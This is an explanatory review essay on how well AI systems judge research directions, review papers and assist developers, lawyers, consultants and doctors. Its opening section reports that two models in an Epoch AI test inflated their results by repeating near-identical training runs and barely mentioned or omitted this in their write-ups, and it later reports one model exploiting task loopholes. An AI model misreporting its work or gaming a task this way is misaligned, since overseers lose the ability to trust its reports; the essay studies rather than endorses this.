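Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. Each got a strong older method to beat and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, but no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

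On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. The models had apparently identified their results as weak, so their failure was at least partly a failure to report honestly.

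As in ResearchGym, the models were compared with a human method that had worked, so the results don't show how often a person would succeed under the same conditions. The test also measures judgement and the ability to carry out an idea together. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet they didn't match its results. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. *TasteVal* separates the two skills better by giving its human experts the same AI programmer and budgets as the systems it tests, so differences should come mainly from the choice of experiments.

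Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked more closely at how agents choose. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

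The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both reviewers found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But one reviewer gave the agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents misjudged which ideas deserved more work. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, when its first method showed some basic success. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches within 14 hours, all of which failed on small tests, and eventually argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, even though their own AI reviewer was still rejecting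 the papers.

That AI reviewer had found many of the same faults as the human experts, including a general conclusion drawn from six failures. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run better experiments or start again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewers, Stanford Agentic Reviewer. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the paper on a rival tool the agents also used, reports a precision of 59.8% for the Stanford tool's comments and 95.5% for those of its own tool.

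The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. However, both reviews were strongly negative, and most of the same problems appeared when the team repeated the project on tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software.

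The team could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

### AI peer reviews against paid experts

The best evidence that AI can have good judgement comes from peer review, in which researchers point out what is wrong with a draft paper. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI with paid experts in each paper's field, a stronger human baseline than the generalists in most of the medical comparisons.

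The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on a draft before they send it to a journal. The study used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

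Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed each paper twice, once with only the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a special prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten pairs each. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) gives the main numbers.

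| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's choices between 134 pairs | AI review preferred in 132, no consistent choice in two |
| Former editors' 30 choices | AI review preferred in 26 |
| Incorrect claims in the AI reviews | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) |
| Incorrect claims in the human reviews | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

GPT-5.5 judged the AI reviews better than the human ones in all seven areas it compared, including theory and methods, so they didn't win on presentation alone. AI judges can favour AI writing, but Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style or compared only reviews of similar length.

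The editors' choices are weaker evidence than they seem because the editors had not read the papers. They could tell whether a criticism was clear and specific, but often not whether it was right. The count of incorrect claims partly makes up for this. Claude may also have learned from research published after the older papers, which the original reviewers could not have done, and King and Worthington ran a separate check for that. King and Worthington have an interest in the result because they help run rapidPeer, but the result does not favour the service's human reviewers.

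Other comparisons of peer reviews are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 papers at a cardiology journal, in which two editors in a blind test rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In the test behind *CMU Paper Reviewer*, scientists judged each comment separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, participants preferred AI reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions, according to the newsletter *Scalene 59*, but those reviews were labelled as AI-generated.

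### Finding faults and setting priorities

The peer reviews and the agents' failed papers can be reconciled, because in both cases AI was good at finding faults in a finished text. An author who wants to improve a draft benefits from a long and accurate list of faults, and rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive. But a researcher deciding whether to abandon a project needs to know which fault is fatal, and the agents had that information but didn't act on it.

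Turner makes a similar distinction between helping authors improve a paper and deciding what a journal should publish. King and Worthington tested only the first and didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision. A model that gives better advice than an expert on almost every draft might still choose the wrong papers for a journal.

Models may also be better at small research decisions than at large ones. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic test that compared the next step a model proposed in real research sessions with the human researcher's. The model's step won 50% of the time with Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% with Claude Mythos. Anthropic has also said that people now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But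 those few decisions could matter more than all the others. Kirgis and colleagues' agents took many sensible steps, but in projects that needed a new approach.

### Why might models' judgement be weak?

**Missing context and unwritten knowledge.** Experienced researchers know many things that nobody publishes, such as which promising techniques fail on larger models, and this knowledge affects their opinions. When Baig and colleagues analysed discussions between researchers, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations of how things would turn out, and another 9% arose because one person didn't know about earlier work.

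If models are held back by missing knowledge, they should improve when someone writes it down for them. The evidence for this is mixed. Most models did better on *TASTE* when they had the researchers' scoring guide. The peer-review result also fits this explanation, since a draft paper contains most of what its reviewer needs. But in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 did not match SDPO even when it was given the full text of the SDPO paper. A stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would give a model a laboratory's records of failed experiments and see whether it then chose better projects.

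**Models normally start each task with no memory of earlier ones**, while a specialist can compare a new case with hundreds of old ones. But storing past cases seems to be less of a problem for models than drawing the right lessons from them. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models could keep notes on what they learned from playing a complex board game, but played no better after 30 games. On *TASTE*, examples of researchers' past preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

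People develop judgement partly by seeing their bad decisions fail, and models may have weak judgement because they get little of this feedback. If so, they should do better where results are quick to measure, as Wei's verifier's law predicts, and they generally do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in models, such as deception. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these faults.

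Quick feedback doesn't solve everything, though. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 was best both at training a small image-recognition program quickly and at exploiting loopholes in the task. In a similar exercise by the AI company Prime Intellect, models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, and none produced a fundamentally new method. Better evidence for this explanation would come from training a model on the long-term results of many research decisions and testing it on new decisions.

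*TastyBench* (2025) tested models' judgement against later outcomes by asking them to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research, since a fashionable paper can gather them faster than an important one.

**Noisy expert labels.** Models might look worse than they are because the experts who set the answers are often wrong themselves. Suppose each pair of proposals has a right answer, and each researcher independently has a probability a of finding it. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

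agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

The 77% agreement on *TASTE* implies that each expert's choice is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match the experts' choices only 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right on about 64% of the pairs. The experts' errors lower every score, but they can't explain why the researchers did better than the models.

Noise is a bigger problem for the idea that experts have excellent judgement in general. By the same formula, the 53% agreement before the discussions implies that a researcher working alone was right only about 62% of the time. The true figure could be even lower, because researchers from the same small community may share the same mistaken preferences. Kirgis and colleagues note that at NeurIPS, an established conference, two committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

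Carrying out the proposals would be the surest way to find out which were better. Claude modelled its proposals on human-written ones, which planned for one or two researchers working for four months with up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that scale, the 50 proposals in *TASTE* would need 200 months of project time and up to $3 million of computing. Even then, a good idea could fail because someone carried it out badly.

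## Do specialists do better work with AI than without it?

Whether AI improves a professional's work depends on what the result is compared with. A specialist with AI can do better than the same specialist alone but worse than the AI alone, as happened with generalist doctors' treatment plans in the NOHARM trial. A novice with AI may come close to a specialist's results without learning the specialist's skills.

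### Are experienced developers faster with AI?

AI made experienced software developers slower in an early 2025 trial that METR (2026) has since tried to repeat. The 16 developers came from major open-source projects and supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They knew their projects well, so they probably had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

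The tools in that trial are now badly out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience. They submitted over 800 tasks.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
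| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later results are compatible with AI having no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

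Holding back even a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial will show no saving.

Other problems made the results still harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

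*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the developers and tasks. The overall speedup was 20% in a scenario that deliberately assumed large gains on the missing work. AI was therefore probably saving experienced developers some time by late 2025, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, and agents have improved a lot since.

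### What do workers say about the time they save?

Surveys suggest much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Depending on the question, the median estimate was that AI had made participants' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value rises less than speed if people spend the time they save on less important tasks.

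There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Participants estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial found that it slowed developers down. The trial involved different people, but they also overestimated how much AI helped them. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial's result.

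Other survey evidence is gloomier, such as Cawley's (2026) *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*. Even if that is true of many workers, it doesn't mean that AI wastes their time. Someone who spends two hours correcting an AI draft still saves time if the report would have taken four hours to write by hand. To measure the time saved, a survey would have to ask workers how long the whole job took with and without AI, and METR's developers misjudged that difference.

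### Better patents, but not always better lawyers

Evidence on quality comes from a three-month trial with patent lawyers, which Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* summarised in October 2026. The economist David Autor wrote the paper with six Google employees. A patent application describes an invention and sets out the legal protection the inventor wants. A careless word such as "must" or "essential" can narrow that protection needlessly.

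A Korean account of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (박정환, 2026), describes its design. The researchers randomly gave 90 of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms a Google writing assistant, while the other 43 kept their usual legal tools. After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted parts of a patent for an imaginary invention. At the end, they were also asked to correct a draft full of mistakes without AI. Patent lawyers from another firm graded all the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

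| Task | Could the AI group use AI? | AI group's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft after 10 days | Yes | 0.34 |
| Writing a draft after 90 days | Yes | 0.38 |
| Correcting a flawed draft, senior lawyers | No | 0.45 |
| Correcting a flawed draft, junior lawyers | No | None on average |

A standard deviation measures how widely the scores of the lawyers without AI were spread. A lead of 0.34 amounts to about ten places in a ranking of 100 such lawyers, so the drafts were noticeably but not dramatically better. These lawyers were specialists doing their usual kind of work, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that specialists do better work with AI than without it. But the trial didn't have the assistant write patents by itself, so it can't show whether the lawyers improved on what AI would have done alone.

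Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers while they had the assistant, but on average they were no better at correcting a draft without it. Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026) quotes Autor's explanation that only lawyers with "foundational mental models" could improve their underlying skills. A senior lawyer can compare the assistant's suggestion with hundreds of earlier patents, while a junior may just accept it.

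The finding about juniors is much less certain than the improvement in drafts. Only 24 juniors corrected the flawed draft, and just seven of them had worked without AI, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain or loss. An AI had written the flawed draft, so senior lawyers who had spent three months with an AI assistant may have learned to recognise typical AI mistakes rather than become better lawyers in general.

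Google made the assistant, paid for the trial and regularly hires the participating firms for patent work. These ties are a reason to treat the reported improvement in drafts with caution, but Google had little to gain from the result for juniors. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that only 91 lawyers completed the whole programme and that three months is too short to show effects on a career.

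### Can a novice with AI replace a specialist?

In a trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), general consultants with ChatGPT did data-science tasks much better than colleagues without it, but not as well as data scientists. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report the trial in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. It began with 573 consultants, most of whom had little or no coding experience. One group got GPT-4 and a 20-minute lesson in using it, and the other got a lesson on ordinary websites that programmers use. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen at random from three, and 487 finished both.

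The tasks were to clean and analyse data with code, judge advice about statistics, and predict football results. The researchers designed them so that ChatGPT could help but would get the answer wrong on its own. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below the data scientists | 14 points below |
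| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below |

Consultants who could already code came within about five points of the data scientists on coding and statistics, so an employer might reasonably give one of them a simple analysis. But in most offices the data scientists would have AI too, and the trial doesn't show how far ahead they would be with it. Current models could probably do much more of these tasks by themselves, so the consultants' results are also a poor guide to what a novice could produce today.

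Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better than the group that hadn't. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they have it on. Three hours of work under time pressure gave the consultants little chance to learn, though, and the group without ChatGPT hadn't learned more either.

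A different trial suggests that beginners can learn from AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz reports that law students who used AI early in an assignment did better on later parts, even after losing access to it. How beginners use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. Students who use it to understand the sources still have to write the argument themselves, but asking for a finished draft lets them avoid both the reading and the writing.

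The consultants who had used ChatGPT became worse at predicting which problems it could solve, which is worrying for anyone who relies on them to check AI's work. For the problems it couldn't solve, they rated its chances of success five to ten percentage points higher than the other group did.

### Do doctors catch an AI's mistakes?

Hospitals often rely on doctors to correct AI drafts, and a trial in a children's emergency department shows that this works for some mistakes but not others. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a discharge summary made from standard templates or one drafted by a language model. They analysed 117 summaries, 58 of which began as AI drafts. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the mistakes were the model's own.

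| Mistake in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the child's record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation written out wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they weren't just signing them. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. A wrong abbreviation is easier to miss because it can look like something the doctor might have written. Reading "PE" as pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) when it means physical examination would be hard to overlook, but many medical abbreviations have meanings that are more alike.

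Reviewers judged that none of the final records had a seriously consequential error. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of such errors with AI could still be as high as 5%. The families understood their instructions about equally well with either kind of summary.

Experience may help a doctor notice errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study of 50 emergency cases in South Korea, describes one AI draft that included a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed this error, but the least experienced did not. The AI drafts also left out six items that the researchers thought belonged there, but the doctors omitted the same items from their handwritten versions 58% of the time, so the omissions may have been fairly unimportant.

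### Automation bias and how to reduce it

Automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine's output too much and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* describes it as a risk when doctors use AI. For example, a doctor might accept an AI's diagnosis of a harmless rash even though the patient has a fever that doesn't fit the diagnosis. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that AI text is just as fluent when it is wrong. This fluency probably makes automation bias worse.

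The missed abbreviations don't prove automation bias, because doctors might overlook the same errors in a colleague's notes. Researchers could test this by giving doctors identical summaries and telling half of them that AI wrote the text and the other half that a colleague did. If the doctors who were told a colleague wrote it caught more errors, trust in AI would be part of the problem.

One way to reduce the risk is for the expert to write first and the AI to check afterwards, so that the expert forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, AI models checked published cancer guidelines written by experts. They found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, as well as substantive problems that human reviewers had missed, such as mathematically invalid scoring formulas. When the same models wrote updates instead, they tended to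 copy earlier mistakes, including an invalid trial number. They looked for errors only when explicitly told to.

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* recommends the same order for medical notes. Writing a note makes doctors think through the patient's problems, and they could lose that skill if they only edit drafts. But this order loses most of the time an AI draft would save, so it makes more sense for a cancer guideline than for a routine letter. The guideline study didn't measure automation bias either, and an expert could still accept a wrong correction.

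Hospitals could also measure which mistakes their doctors miss. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's original drafts with the final records instead of counting edits, because a doctor can change much of a draft and still miss the important error. If a hospital found that doctors often missed wrongly expanded abbreviations, it could have the software highlight every abbreviation it expands or leave abbreviations unexpanded.

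### When a reviewer makes good AI work worse

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule an AI that was right. In the South Korean study, judges rated the notes for completeness from 1 to 5. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports average scores of 4.03 for the doctors' own notes, 4.34 for the unedited AI drafts and 4.23 for the edited drafts. AI helped the doctors write fuller notes, but their edits made the drafts slightly less complete. They may have cut some details on purpose, since a shorter note can be more useful to the next doctor.

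Some people conclude that doctors should leave certain decisions entirely to AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argued that AI alone could outperform both doctors and doctors using AI, and that keeping a human involved may make care worse. The article makes an argument about where medicine is heading and does not report a trial. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company.

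The argument does have a sound basis in arithmetic. Let e be the share of cases an AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o

Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors. The table shows how often the reviewer can wrongly overrule the AI before review does more harm than good.

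| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Highest tolerable rate of wrong overruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |

As AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right answers that they might wrongly change. For example, a doctor who wrongly overrules 2% of correct diagnoses would improve a system that is wrong 10% of the time but make one that is wrong 1% of the time considerably worse.

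But the formula counts all errors equally. A doctor who sometimes orders an unnecessary scan but catches every lethal dose may be worth having as a reviewer even if average accuracy falls slightly. The result also depends on what the reviewer knows. A doctor who can examine the patient has evidence the AI lacks, and will probably be right more often when overruling it than someone who has only the written record the AI was given.

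### Who is responsible when the doctor and the AI disagree?

A doctor who overrules an AI takes a legal risk as well as a medical one. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports research in which mock jurors considered two imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

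When a doctor missed a bleed that an AI had flagged, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. For a missed cancer that the AI had flagged, the figure was 78.7%. In both cases, they sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem. The participants were eligible for jury service, according to Xi and Shroff (2025), but they didn't sit through a real trial with expert witnesses, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often doctors would lose in court.

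Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate. This is sensible, because a jury sees only the one case in which rejecting the AI's warning turned out badly. Suppose ten of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags nine of them along with 50 healthy scans. Of its 59 warnings, 50 (85%) are false, so a careful radiologist has to reject most of them.

The legal risk gives doctors a reason to follow an AI even when they think it is wrong. A radiologist who accepts a false warning may put the patient through the expense and worry of another scan, but one who rejects a true warning may be sued. Bettelheim reports that Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries about an increase in such "defensive medicine". Like automation bias, fear of lawsuits could encourage doctors to defer to AI.

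American law generally holds doctors responsible for negligence even when an AI was involved, while the companies that sell the AI face limited risk, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Hospitals may share the responsibility in some cases. Nordqvist notes that the US patent office likewise expects patent lawyers to check the accuracy of what they submit, whoever or whatever wrote it.

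The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants to change this. It proposes giving doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The proposal also targets contract clauses that determine who pays if an AI vendor faces a claim (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November 2026, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

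Doctors would benefit from such laws, but the AMA's argument has merit. If doctors correct only about a quarter of one kind of error, making them pay for the rest won't keep those errors out of the drafts, while the developer might be able to. But a doctor with complete legal protection would have less reason to check carefully. Dividing responsibility according to who could realistically have prevented the error would avoid both problems, though courts might find it hard to establish who that was.

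Radiologists may be able to protect themselves from malpractice liability by reading a scan twice. Penn State describes a study of how radiologists' use of AI affects whether people blame them, based on an imaginary case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that mock jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice. The study did not test whether a second reading finds more bleeds, and reading every scan twice could use up the time that a hospital had hoped to save with AI.
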